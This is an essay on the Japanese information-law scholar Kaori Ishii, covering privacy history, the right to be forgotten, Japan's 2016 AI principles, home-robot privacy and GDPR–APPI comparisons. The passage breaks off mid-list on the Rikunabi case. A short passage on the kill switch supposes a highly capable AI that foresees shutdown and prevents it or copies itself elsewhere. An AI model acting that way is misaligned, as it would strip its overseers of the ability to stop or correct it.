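# Kaori Ishii on privacy law and AI regulation in Japan and abroad

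## From legal practice to a history of the right to privacy, 1999 to 2015

Kaori Ishii (石井夏生利) is a Japanese scholar of information law at Chuo University. She compares Japan's rules on privacy and personal data with those of the European Union, the United States and Canada, and has since extended the comparison to robots, avatars and generative AI. After qualifying, she worked from 1999 as a lawyer and then in a company's legal department, where she was responsible for work on a new law on personal information. In a Chuo University profile of her research, *プライバシー権の本質を探り、個人情報保護法制のあり方を明らかにする*, she recalls that this job made her want to study the field. She entered Chuo's graduate school while working, received her doctorate in 2007, taught at the University of Tsukuba from 2010 and returned to Chuo as a professor in 2019. She has been dean of its Faculty of Global Informatics since November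 2025, according to the university. In *個人情報保護法改正論議の必読書*, a recommendation of her book on EU law, Masao Horibe (2020) counted four long books that she had written alone in the twelve years or so after her doctorate.

Ishii had to deal with the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which Japan enacted in 2003. It requires businesses that keep databases of personal information to use the data only for the purposes for which they hold it, and to correct false entries when the person concerned asks. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which Horibe once chaired, supervises the Act. Its best-known foreign counterpart is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018.

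Both are hard law, meaning binding rules. Soft law consists of guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty, such as the 1980 recommendation on personal data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An article in the magazine *法律文化* (2002), published shortly before the APPI passed, contrasted the EU, where a 1995 directive had led member states to work on their own legislation, with the United States, which relied mainly on self-regulation in the private sector and had statutes for a few areas such as cable television and video records.

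Ishii's early work is about how data protection statutes grew out of the right to privacy. A person asserts the right to privacy in court against whoever has exposed his or her private life, and the judge weighs the harm against other interests, above all free speech. A data protection statute like the APPI instead places duties on organisations in advance, and those duties cover ordinary facts, such as a customer's address, as well as shameful ones.

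### From the right to be let alone to data protection

Her 2008 monograph, *個人情報保護法の理念と現代的課題* (principles and contemporary issues of the personal information protection law), followed a doctoral thesis on the historical development of the same subject. Its subtitle refers to the history of the right to privacy and an international perspective. She returned to the American part of that history in a 2012 article, *プライバシー・個人情報の「財産権論」*, on whether personal information can be property, where she refers readers to the book for details of that history's starting point.

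That starting point is "The Right to Privacy", an 1890 essay by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They drew on English judgments that stopped people from publishing others' lectures, etchings and portrait photographs. The judges had relied on property (mostly copyright), breach of trust or implied contract, which Warren and Brandeis thought too weak. They wrote that the law was really protecting an inviolate personality, and they proposed a separate right "to be let alone", which people could enforce through tort, the law of civil wrongs.

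Many lawsuits followed, and in 1960 the scholar William Prosser sorted them into four torts: intrusion, public disclosure of private facts, placing someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. He added that the right belongs to the person alone and that nobody can transfer it.

Computers changed the debate about privacy. Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Westin and Arthur Miller, who published a book on data banks in 1971, both called for legislation, and from the 1970s the United States passed a series of statutes on personal information. The two halves of Ishii's subject are linked because the statutes were a response to a newer idea of privacy as control over information, which had grown out of the older idea of being left alone.

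Ishii considers the "privacy" that the right protects and the "personal information" that a statute covers to be very closely related but hard to map onto each other. Depending on the theorist, information about oneself may mean whatever identifies a person, only what people need to keep private to protect respect, self-esteem and love, or a person's body, voice and movements. Ishii herself holds that privacy protects attributes of the personality and is a basic human right rooted in natural law. On that view, a data protection statute is more than a set of rules for orderly record-keeping, although she admits that the outer limits of the right are unclear.

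The outline of this history is not controversial, and Hiroshi Miyashita, in *プライバシー・個人情報保護の新世代*, divides the period since 1890 into the same two generations. The implications for Japanese law are less settled. Kojiro Murakami, in *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察*, reports that control over one's own information has long been the prevailing theory among Japan's constitutional lawyers, but that more and more of them now attack it, partly because big data and AI make real consent hard to obtain. Hiromitsu Takagi's *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ⑽* (2025) is the tenth instalment of a series on which "rights and interests of individuals" the APPI exists to protect.

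### Personal information as property

Ishii considered whether people should own their personal information, given that companies trade in it. The question arose because of "lifelogs", the records that people leave when they browse the web, carry a phone or pass a ticket gate with a travel card.

The case for ownership is mainly economic. A company that sells data about its customers keeps the gain and leaves any harm with them. If it had to buy the data first, it would bear that cost, and each person could set a price based on how much they valued privacy. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed had distinguished two relevant kinds of rule in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take a thing must pay a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it and pay an amount that a court or other public body sets afterwards. Lawrence Lessig, in *Code* (1999), wanted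 a property rule for personal data, with software to make it practical. Users would enter their preferences once, and an "electronic butler" would then bargain with every website they visited.

Pamela Samuelson raised the most damaging objection in 2000. Property can normally be resold freely, but someone who sells personal information to one company for one purpose may care a great deal who buys it next, whereas someone who sells a car usually doesn't care who drives it later. Paul Schwartz added that the market would fail anyway, since companies collect data without people noticing and people accept whatever standard terms they see. He also pointed out that Lessig had used Calabresi and Melamed selectively. A liability rule suits cases with many parties and high bargaining costs, conditions that are common on the internet.

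In 2004, Schwartz changed his mind and accepted property in personal data as a "bundle of interests" with a built-in restriction. A person could make a first transfer of their data, but any further transfer, or use by an unrelated company, would need that person's new consent.

Ishii rejects this version too. She argues that exclusive control and free transfer distinguish property from other rights, so a theory that limits both has little reason to use the word "property". People can also bargain and be paid without property rights, because a contract requires an offer, an acceptance, definite terms and a remedy for breach whether it concerns a property right or a personality right. On a practical level, she warns that ownership looks like a strong right but makes individuals responsible for protecting themselves in the market. She also warns that since much of the commercial value arises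 only when a company combines many people's data, a theory that assigns the right according to value may end up giving it to the company. She is not persuaded by Schwartz's change of mind, because he had shown at most that the objections were not fatal, and she thinks a new right needs better support than that.

Ishii's argument from the nature of property will persuade only those who share her definition, and she herself cites a textbook, by Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, that defines property as a bundle of rights. On that definition, Schwartz's restricted right is still property. Her argument from contract is stronger but leaves a gap, because a contract binds only the people who made it. A promise by the first buyer does not stop the third, who is the one Schwartz was worried about. In Japan, the APPI fills some of this gap because its limits on use bind a business whether or not it ever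 dealt with the person. Ishii concedes that nobody who holds the personality theory, herself included, can explain clearly why such a right should exclude others as ownership does.

The idea has had serious supporters in Japan. Koichiro Hayashi and Ichiro Nakamura, in *個人データの知的財産的保護の可能性*, proposed setting aside the personality element for the time being and treating personal data as transferable, by analogy with American copyright. Hayashi and Ishii disagreed on this point, though they had written together on digital forensics in 2008. As recently as 2025, Nozomi Yamada's *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（2）* placed personal information at the intersection of property and personality rights.

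Lifelogs raised a harder problem for Ishii's position. Six months after the property article, she published a short paper on big data. In its abstract, which appears in Chuo University's record of her work, she described a shift from actively claiming control over one's information to defensive claims, such as the EU's proposed right to be forgotten and the American "Do Not Track", both backed by strong enforcement. She then asked whether the theory of the right to privacy can protect data that do not necessarily identify anyone. If privacy protects personality, it is not obvious whose personality an anonymous record of clicks belongs to, yet such a record can be enough to sort and target people. She left this question for further study, along with the question of what "permission" to use lifelogs consists of. From 2012 to 2015 she led a project on identifiability and consent in online advertising.

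### The right to be forgotten and the Japanese courts

One of those defensive claims soon gave her a chance to make a prediction. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper had printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Years after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still returned the notices. On 13 May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that Google had to remove the links, even if the newspaper's own page was lawful. The court reasoned that searching for a name gives any user a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. The person's rights therefore generally outweigh both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, unless there is a special reason, such as the person's role in public life.

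Ishii (2015), in *The meanings of the "right to be forgotten" and surrounding discussions*, judged that the ruling strongly favoured the individual and would have little influence on Japanese courts. She also considered the right less novel than its name suggested, because it extends protection against a traditional form of privacy invasion, revealing someone's past without consent. In slides presented to a working group of the communications ministry that April, *個人情報の削除権に関する最近の動向* (2015), she added that "forgotten" overstates the effect of delisting, which makes a fact easier to forget but leaves the page online.

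Within the year, a Japanese court seemed to prove her wrong. Police had arrested a man in November 2011 for paying for sex with a minor, and he had paid a fine of 500,000 yen. More than three years later, a search for his name and home prefecture still produced 49 results about the arrest. The Saitama District Court ordered Google to remove them. When it confirmed the order in December 2015, it wrote that even an offender has a "right to be forgotten" by society after a certain time. According to The Japan Times' *Japanese court recognizes right to be forgotten in suit against Google* (2016), no Japanese court had used the term before when ordering a removal; earlier decisions had cited the right to privacy.

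The Tokyo High Court overturned the decision about seven months later, in July 2016, finding that the right had no explicit basis in Japanese statute and was in substance no different from an ordinary claim to protect one's honour or privacy. The Japan Times (2017) noted that the Supreme Court upheld that result on 31 January 2017 without addressing the right to be forgotten. In its own English translation of the ruling, the Supreme Court of Japan starts from the interest in not having private facts published without due reason and cites a Japanese precedent from 1981.

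The Court then held that a search company must delete a result only if the person's interest *clearly* outweighs the reasons for showing it. In weighing the two, a court must consider the nature of the fact, how far the search spreads it, the harm done, the person's social position, the purpose of the original article and what has changed since. The Court gave two reasons for this standard. Search results are partly the company's own expression, because its programs follow its editorial policy, and search engines are a foundation for the flow of information online. The Court ruled against the man because child prostitution remained a matter of public concern and results that required a search for his name and prefecture would reach a limited audience. His years of work and family life since the fine were not enough to change the outcome.

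So the prediction about the courts held, apart from the short-lived Saitama decision. The EU ruling may still have had a wider influence. Ishii (2021), in *「忘れられる権利」を巡る近時の議論*, writes that developments in the EU set off a lively academic debate in Japan while rulings on search results accumulated. Nobody can count those rulings accurately because most of the lower-court decisions before 2017 never appeared in the law reports, as Mika Nakajima points out in *検索結果の削除と忘れられる権利* (2019).

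Her other claim held up only in part. The High Court's reasoning was close to hers, and the man's interest in not having his rehabilitation disturbed goes back to a 1994 Supreme Court judgment. But if delisting were simply an extension of the old privacy claim, one would expect the old balancing test to apply. The word "clearly" makes it harder to win against a search engine, which Ishii had not predicted in the abstract of her 2015 article.

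She wrote notes on the decision in 2017 and 2018, and by 2021 she was openly critical of its effects. Courts had since rejected claims from a man convicted twelve years earlier of withdrawing money for a phone fraud ring, and from a former company president whose firm's bankruptcy proceedings had closed six years before. Ishii warned that if such rulings became routine, the interest in rehabilitation could come to exist in name only. Facts about a crime may at first be a matter of public concern but become more sensitive with time, and the APPI classes a criminal record as information needing special care. She wanted judges to consider the rules under which prosecutions lapse and sentences lose their effect, and to look again at the EU debate. She had predicted that the European ruling would matter little in Japan, but she did not think its lack of influence was a good thing.

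The APPI offers almost nothing to people in Japan who want a search result removed. A search engine indexes strings of text without distinguishing personal names from place names or company names, so on the accepted reading it does not keep a "personal information database" and its operator falls outside the Act. EU law treats the same operator as a "controller" of personal data, with all the resulting duties. In Japan, people therefore have to go to court and rely on a personality right, the kind of right that Warren and Brandeis had in mind in 1890.

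## The ministry's first AI principles and her study of AI robots, 2016 to 2017

In her work on lifelogs, Ishii had asked whether privacy law can protect data that people leave behind without noticing. The question became harder once the machines that collect such data could also learn from it. In 2016 she joined the AI Network Review Meeting (AIネットワーク化検討会議), the first group of experts that the Japanese government asked to consider principles for AI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) announced the group on 27 January. According to the ministry's slides of April 2016, the members were to look ahead to the 2040s, describe the society Japan should aim for, and assess the effects and risks of connecting AI systems through networks.

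### Her part in the meeting

The meeting had 36 members, including engineers, economists, philosophers and lawyers. Ishii, then an associate professor at Tsukuba, was listed in April 2016 as a member of the main meeting and the 19-member subcommittee on law and risk, but not of the subcommittees on the economy or on society and people. The programme up to mid-April lists no talk by her, and the subcommittee's minutes do not list her as present on 16 May, when other members presented risk scenarios for robots.

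Ishii contributed a memo, submitted in advance, with proposals on a 2015 report by an earlier ministry study group. That group had already called for principles on AI research and development. The footnotes to the 2016 meeting's interim report, *AIネットワーク化が拓く智連社会* (2016), cite her memo for two of the eight draft principles, on helping users and on privacy. Under the privacy principle, her memo is the only work cited for assessing a system's effects on privacy and for keeping robots from intruding on home life. For privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a system from the start, the footnotes cite both Ishii and Fumio Shimpo, a Keio University professor who had proposed eight principles for robot law in 2015. For rules on profiling, they cite the constitutional lawyer Tatsuhiko Yamamoto.

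In October 2016 the ministry replaced the meeting with the AI Network Society conference (AIネットワーク社会推進会議). A list from about 2017 does not include Ishii among the members of the conference or its two subcommittees. A later list includes her as a member of the conference's AI Economy Study Group (AI経済検討会). In February 2023 she presented slides on protecting user information, *2030年の未来社会と利用者情報保護*, to a committee of the ministry's advisory council.

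### Eight principles for developers

The members modeled the principles partly on the privacy and security guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Many countries use those guidelines as a common reference, and the members wanted the same for AI. In April 2016 they proposed that the principles contain at least the following.

| Principle | What developers should do |
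|---|---|
| Transparency | Make it possible to explain and verify what the system does |
| User assistance | Support users and give them suitable opportunities to choose |
| Controllability | Keep the system under human control |
| Security | Make the system robust and reliable |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the life or health of users or third parties |
| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users or third parties |
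| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development |
| Accountability | Answer to users and others with a stake in the system |

Under its privacy principle, the interim report distinguishes three kinds of privacy. Spatial privacy is the peace of a person's private life, which a robot can disturb by entering a room or watching what happens there. Informational privacy concerns personal data, and the suggested protections include anonymisation, encryption and limits on access. Biological privacy concerns data from the body, including brain signals. A robot in a living room can simultaneously violate spatial privacy, which is close to the old right to be let alone, and informational privacy, which belongs to the data protection tradition that began with computers.

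Two weeks later, the minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented the eight principles to other governments at the meeting of G7 information and communications ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, which she chaired. She handed out an English paper based on the interim report and proposed that the G7 countries lead an international discussion of AI principles with help from the OECD. The meeting's final report, *AIネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), records that the other countries agreed to the discussion. None of them adopted the eight principles. Ministry slides from January 2017 show that the framework Takaichi had in mind was non-binding.

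The successor conference turned the draft into guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, adding a ninth principle on collaboration between systems. It published separate guidelines for the use of AI in 2019, and in 2024 the government merged these and other texts into the voluntary guidelines businesses now use. Ishii was not on the bodies that wrote the 2017 text, so only the 2016 draft can count as partly her work.

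### Risk scenarios for robots

The review meeting finished on 20 June 2016 with a report that included a chapter of risk scenarios. The members chose robots as their test case because people can easily picture what might go wrong with a physical machine. For each scenario they asked when the risk might arise, how likely it was, how much damage it could do and what further harm might follow. They then considered who should manage the risk and how to explain it to the public. The final report credits members Ryota Akasaka, Yoichiro Itakura, Tatsuya Kurosaka and Takafumi Nakanishi with particular help on the scenarios. Itakura, a lawyer, had presented the part on consumers, privacy and human dignity in May.

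In one scenario, an attacker hacks a robot and can then use it to leak information or operate it against its owner's wishes. The members classed hacking as a failure of function and privacy as a matter of rights, but here hacking leads directly to a privacy violation. The overview of the interim report describes two more privacy risks that do not require an attacker. People may lose control of their information because they cannot see what a system collects and how it uses it. A system may also infer their beliefs, health or future behaviour from data that seemed harmless. The members expected privacy risks to appear while AI systems still worked separately, then to grow as the systems exchanged data and, later, as they connected to human brains.

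English-language coverage concentrated on more distant dangers. Whalen (2016), in *Rogue Robots*, opened by asking whether robots could demand the vote, become criminals or revolt. The members had expected people to lose control of AI only at the last of their four stages of development, but they concluded from the scenarios that this could happen much earlier on a small scale. An intruder might take control of a robot's built-in software, or a driver who had grown used to a self-driving car might be unable to take over when it failed. Problems could also spread from one robot to others through the network. The scenarios, which the members called a trial and wanted revised regularly, are reasoned guesses about what could happen, with no data on how often it does.

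### What a learning robot does to privacy law

Ishii drew on the ministry's work in "Comparative legal study on privacy and personal data protection for robots equipped with artificial ...", which *AI & Society* published online in 2017 and in print in 2019. She names profiling, discriminatory decisions, a lack of transparency and obstacles to consent as the main problems, and adds that machine learning makes a robot's behaviour hard to predict.

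These problems are connected. For example, a household robot might record a man coughing at night, and its software might profile him by inferring that he has a lung disease. If an insurer obtains the inference and charges him more, he may suffer discrimination, and if the software cannot show how it reached its conclusion, he has little chance of proving it wrong. He may have agreed to the recording when he bought the robot, but even the manufacturer may not have known then that the recordings could reveal an illness. Data protection law usually requires a company to state its purpose before it collects data, but a learning system can find new uses for the data afterwards.

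Ishii compares the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, whose laws protected people differently at the time. The EU had adopted the GDPR, with rules on profiling and a duty to build in data protection. The United States had no general privacy statute for companies. Its Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2012 it had recommended privacy by design to businesses but could not require it. Canada had a general statute for the private sector that relied heavily on consent. Japan's amended APPI came fully into force in May 2017, but it had no general right to object to profiling and no duty of privacy by design.

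Canada is also important to the comparison because Ann Cavoukian developed privacy by design there in the 1990s, at the office of the privacy commissioner of Ontario, which she later headed. In 2009 she set out seven principles. Designers should prevent harm, make privacy the default setting and build it into the system. They should also avoid trading privacy off against other goals, protect data from collection to deletion, keep the system open to inspection and put the user's interests first. An international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed the approach in 2010.

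### A visitor and a home robot

Suppose a family owns a companion robot with a camera and a microphone. The manufacturer keeps the recordings on its servers and uses them to improve the robot's face and speech recognition. A friend comes to dinner and talks about her divorce and her medication.

The family accepted the manufacturer's terms when it set up the robot, but it cannot consent for the friend. The manufacturer could program the robot to ask for her consent at the door, but by then the camera would already have captured her face. To refuse, she may have to ask her hosts to switch off a robot they rely on. Even if she agrees, she cannot know what the company will later learn from her voice. In Japan the company might not have to ask her, because the APPI generally lets a business collect ordinary personal information if it announces its purpose. The law requires consent mainly for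 sensitive information and for passing data to others.

A manufacturer that followed privacy by design would deal with most of this before selling the robot, so the friend would not have to read or decide anything. The robot would process images and sound on its own chip and delete any data about people outside the household. It would send no recordings to the company unless the family changed the setting, and a light would show when the camera was on. The family could also keep the robot out of the bedroom.

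This is a strong argument for Ishii's approach, because good design protects even a visitor who has no contract with the manufacturer. Her approach also fits the ministry's privacy principle, which covers third parties as well as users.

The protection is incomplete, however, because the robot needs to detect the visitor to avoid bumping into her. The family can also change the settings without telling her, and the manufacturer can change them in a software update. Consent still has a role when people want more recording than the default allows, for example when an elderly woman wants the robot to call her daughter if she falls.

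### Should privacy by design be voluntary?

Ishii puts privacy by design first among her proposals and describes it as a flexible, "soft-legal" approach. Flexibility is attractive because a detailed rule about today's robots may not suit a machine that learns new behaviour after it is sold.

But Article 25 of the GDPR had already made data protection by design a legal duty when her paper appeared, although the regulation did not apply until May 2018. An organisation that decides how and why to process personal data must build in suitable safeguards and, by default, use only the data it needs for each purpose. Breaking this duty can bring a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The article does not prescribe any particular technology, but the organisation must consider the state of the art, the cost, the context and the risk to people.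 Flexibility is therefore a good reason to leave the choice of safeguards open, but not to make the duty itself voluntary.

Voluntary privacy by design also has an incentive problem, familiar from the debate about property in personal data, because it relies on the company that profits from the data to collect less. Some companies will do so to win customers' trust, but a visitor is not a customer and cannot choose a better robot.

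Soft law does have one advantage here, since the ministry's draft principles addressed developers directly. Article 25 binds the organisation that controls the processing, which is not always the one that designed the machine. If a hotel buys a robot and runs it on its own servers, the duty falls on the hotel, and the manufacturer may have none under that article. It seems better to combine guidance for those who build robots with an enforceable duty for those who use them to process data than to rely on either alone.

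Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher whom Ishii cites, objects to strong forms of privacy by design on other grounds. Data protection law depends on judgements about context that programmers cannot easily turn into code. A system that makes every breach impossible may also take the choice away from the person it is meant to protect, who might have had good reasons to share something. Pagallo would limit privacy by design to strengthening the autonomy that people already have. His objection is strongest against fixed technical barriers and weaker against a protective default that people can change. In the home robot case, though, it matters who can change the default, because if only the family can, the family gains autonomy at the visitor's expense.

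### Choice, noise and the kill switch

Ishii's second proposal, for technical measures that follow a person's choices in context, partly answers this objection. The friend's phone might send a signal that the robot may recognise her but not store her voice, and she might choose differently in a clinic. The idea resembles Lessig's electronic butler, but without the sale of data. It would need a common standard that manufacturers follow, and a signal unique to one person could become another way to track her.

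Her third proposal is more work on differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from statistics about many, and on the algorithmic black box, meaning systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. Explaining such a system's decision helps the man whose insurer thinks he is ill.

The method adds random noise to a calculation. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except for one home's record. A calculation M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

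Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller the number ε, the less the result can reveal about whether that home's record was in the database. Suppose a manufacturer wants to publish how many homes had a visitor last week. One home can change the count by at most one. With ε set at 0.1, the manufacturer can add noise that averages about 10 homes in either direction. No result then becomes more than about 10.5 per cent likelier because of any one home. In a count of 50,000 homes the error hardly matters.

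Differential privacy would protect the friend from readers of the published figure, but the manufacturer might still hold the original recordings. The manufacturer could also learn a general pattern, such as a link between coughing and disease, and apply it to her. Differential privacy therefore supplements the design choices in the robot but cannot replace them.

Ishii lists a "kill switch" last and reserves it for the possibility that AI surpasses human intelligence. The interim report had already included an emergency stop under controllability, with a reference to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. There the stop was one of several ways to control a system's abilities, along with limits on those abilities and on access to networks, and it did not depend on AI surpassing human intelligence.

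The members' scenarios support the broader use. A family whose robot an intruder has taken over needs a reliable off switch now, however limited the robot's intelligence. A switch is least dependable in the extreme case that Ishii has in mind, because a system more capable than its operators might foresee the shutdown and prevent it, or copy itself elsewhere first. A switch would have to work together with the other controls on the ministry's list, installed well before anyone needed them. It also gives only limited privacy protection, because it stops the robot from recording but does nothing about recordings that have already left the house.

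## EU data protection law and Japan's amendments, 2017 to 2025

Data protection law governs what a manufacturer may do with recordings that have already left the house, and Japanese lawyers usually compare their own statute with the GDPR. Ishii gave EU law a chapter in the 2017 edition of *個人情報保護法の現在と未来* (the present and future of personal information protection law) and, with Taro Komukai, wrote *概説GDPR* (2019), an introduction for general readers. A longer study followed a few months later.

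Ishii (2020) observes in the preface to *EUデータ保護法* that since the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, people in Japan had thought mainly about what it would cost businesses and whether the EU would approve Japan's system. She wanted readers to see it as one of several EU data laws. The book also covers a directive on police and criminal justice, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, and a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications, which the Commission said in 2025 it would withdraw. All three are based on the right to the protection of personal data in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and rely on expert, independent authorities with wide powers and sanctions. Her closing chapter on Japan deals only with the APPI, and she left telecommunications and criminal justice for later work.

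The two statutes differ most on the following points.

| | GDPR | APPI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give | No definition in the statute; businesses need it mainly for sensitive information, new purposes and passing data to others |
| Profiling | A definition, a right to object and limits on fully automated decisions | No definition and no specific right |
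| Portability | A machine-readable copy and, where feasible, direct transfer to another service | An electronic copy, but no direct transfer |
| Sanctions | Administrative fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover | No administrative fines; a criminal fine of up to 100 million yen for a company that disobeys a PPC order |

### Consent

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent, and another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them. A Japanese business needs no such ground to collect ordinary personal information.

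"Consent" also means different things in the two systems. In an article on privacy and competition law, Ishii (2019) uses mergers to show why this matters. If a retailer takes over a company that runs a fitness app, the APPI lets the app's user data pass to the retailer without the users' consent. The GDPR has no equivalent provision, so the parties would need a legal ground for the transfer. She warns readers to consider such differences before applying EU arguments to Japan. Another of her articles, on the concept of consent in EU data protection law, won a prize from KDDI's research institute in March 2020.

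Yamada (2026) finds that consent in Japan has become an empty formality and that remedies and enforcement are weak. Copying the EU's stricter definition of consent would only partly address the first problem, because it does not help people who agree to everything they see on a screen.

### Profiling and automated decisions

Ishii had named profiling as one of the main problems with AI robots, and in 2018 and 2019 she wrote articles on its regulation. The GDPR's rules on profiling cover any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. People can object to profiling in certain situations, and a company must always stop if they object to profiling for direct marketing.

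Article 22 goes further by restricting decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the case, and can contest the decision.

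A company could try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it.

Japan has no counterpart to Article 22, and the APPI has a further gap where companies infer sensitive facts, such as a household's religion from its viewing history. According to a commentary reproduced by the communications ministry (総務省), information that merely allows someone to guess a sensitive trait does not generally count as sensitive under the APPI, though guessing the trait from large amounts of data may still infringe the right to privacy. In its guidelines, the ministry tells broadcasters to take care not to make such guesses. The Court of Justice took the opposite view of EU law in August 2022, in a case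 about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests. It held that publishing the name of someone's partner involves sensitive data, because the name can reveal that person's sexual orientation.

PPC guidelines have narrowed the gap a little. A business that analyses people's behaviour or interests must describe its purpose clearly enough for them to anticipate the analysis, but the guidelines give them no right to stop it.

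### Moving data to another service

The GDPR also introduced a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another. In *Discussions on the Right to Data Portability from Legal Perspectives*, Ishii (2018) examined whether this right works, whether the law should regulate portability at all, and whether antitrust law could serve the same purpose instead.

The right to data portability lets customers take the data they have "provided" to a service. European regulators include data that the service observes, such as a list of books bought online or a record of bank transactions, but not what the company works out for itself, such as a credit score or a profile of the customer's tastes. In the United States, the Obama administration encouraged portability by starting schemes through which people could download their health, energy and student data, but in January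 2017 it advised against making portability compulsory.

Antitrust law is of little help to competitors, because American and European courts generally let even a dominant company choose whom it deals with. In the EU, a competitor seeking access must show that what it needs is indispensable, that the refusal keeps a new product off the market, and that there is no good reason for the refusal. In 2007 an American court dismissed a claim that MySpace had acted unlawfully by blocking videos from a rival site.

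Ishii called the GDPR's right to data portability "the first promising provision" but thought data protection and antitrust would be difficult to combine in a single law. Antitrust authorities may want competitors to share data, while data protection authorities want individuals to control their own data. She concluded that any antitrust duty to make data portable should depend on the kind of platform.

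The EU later took a similar course with its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which requires only the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to give users continuous access to their data and let them move it. Japan's 2024 law on competition in smartphone software likewise requires a few designated companies to let users move their data. Ishii sat on the Japan Fair Trade Commission's study group on smartphone software from September 2024 to July 2025, according to Chuo University's record.

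### Fines

The GDPR's maximum fines attracted much of the early attention in Japan. In the month the regulation took effect, a guide published by the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment (JOI, 2018) warned that many companies were still unprepared.

Under the APPI, the PPC normally begins with guidance or a recommendation and may then issue an order. A company risks a criminal fine only if it disobeys the order, so one that profits from breaking the rules and stops when told to may keep what it earned. The 2020 amendment set the maximum fine at 100 million yen, which is well under a million euros. Under the GDPR, the maximum for a group with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros is 400 million euros.

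In her article on competition law, Ishii asked whether Japan should add administrative fines, which the Fair Trade Commission can already impose on cartels. The question came up again in the talks that led to the 2026 amendment bill.

### The 2019 adequacy arrangement

The two systems were far apart, as the fines show, but on 23 January 2019 the EU and Japan each recognised the other's protection of personal data. An EU adequacy decision allows data to flow to a foreign country without further safeguards. Protection there must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but the rules need not be identical. A French hotel group can therefore send its guests' bookings to a subsidiary in Tokyo much as it would to one in Madrid. Japan made a matching designation under the APPI's rules on transfers abroad. Horibe, who was responsible for Japan's side of the talks, counts 80 rounds and 300 hours of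 discussion.

The PPC had to add supplementary rules to close several gaps. They are binding, but they apply only to data that arrive from the EU under the arrangement and, in the current version cited by the Japan Financial Services Association, from the United Kingdom. A business that receives such data must do the following:

- treat information about sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive;
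- respect people's rights over data even if it plans to delete them within six months, a case the APPI then excluded;
- keep to the purpose for which it received the data;
- tell people about the circumstances of a further transfer abroad if it relies on their consent;
- treat data as anonymous only if nobody can reverse the process.

Suppose the Tokyo subsidiary keeps files on a French and a Japanese employee who both belong to trade unions. If the French employee's file came from France under the arrangement, only that employee's membership counts as sensitive. In December 2018, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, questioned whether people in Japan could withdraw their consent.

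Ishii saw the process as the first outside evaluation of Japan's system, and thought Japan would have to keep working on a range of problems to retain the decision. She describes Japanese scholars of information law as having two jobs, explaining foreign law accurately at home and explaining Japanese law abroad. Her book does the first. Her English article "Advancements in the Personal Information Protection System in Japan" (*Global Privacy Law Review*, October 2020) and her 2024 article for *Privacy Laws & Business* do the second. The 2024 article notes that the first review of the arrangement ended on 4 April 2023. The Commission concluded that the two systems had moved closer together since 2019, largely because Japan had amended its law twice.

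### The amendments of 2020 and 2021

Ishii attributes Japan's repeated amendments partly to the GDPR. They also stem from the 2015 amendment, which required the government to review the law every three years in light of international trends, technology and new industries. The 2020 amendment renewed that requirement and came fully into force on 1 April 2022, as the law firm Miyake notes.

From 2015 to 2019, Ishii led a project comparing several countries' laws on data leaks and improper collection. In her final grant report, she pointed out that the 2015 amendment had regulated brokers who trade in lists of names but had not required companies to report breaches. She thought the new round of reform might change that. Since 2022, businesses have had to tell both the PPC and the people affected about serious breaches, such as those in which sensitive information or the data of more than 1,000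 people may have leaked.

The 2020 amendment also widened people's right to have a business stop using their data, let them request electronic copies, and ended the six-month exclusion for everyone. It introduced a general ban on using personal information in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts. The ban may cover some discriminatory profiling, but its wording is vague and does not specifically mention automated decisions.

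Before the 2021 amendment, Japan had separate statutes for businesses, national government bodies and independent administrative agencies, while local governments had their own ordinances. The amendment merged the three statutes, set common rules for local governments and put the PPC in charge of supervising all these bodies. Kyo Nakata (2022) cautions against calling the result a single regime, because the amendment mostly keeps the differences between public and private bodies, even though they now share a definition of personal information. Ishii wrote about the PPC's new role in August 2021 and about local governments in December 2022.

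### Rikunabi and the rule on cookie data

The 2020 amendment also closed a loophole that a recruitment site had exploited. Recruit Career ran Rikunabi, a website where Japanese students look for their first job. From 2018 it sold employers scores predicting how likely each applicant was to turn down an offer.

Suppose a student called Aya has applied to a carmaker. In the early version of the service, the scoring worked roughly as follows:

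1. The carmaker gave Recruit Career data on the previous year's applicants, including who had declined an offer.
2. Recruit Career looked for patterns in the pages those applicants had visited on Rikunabi.
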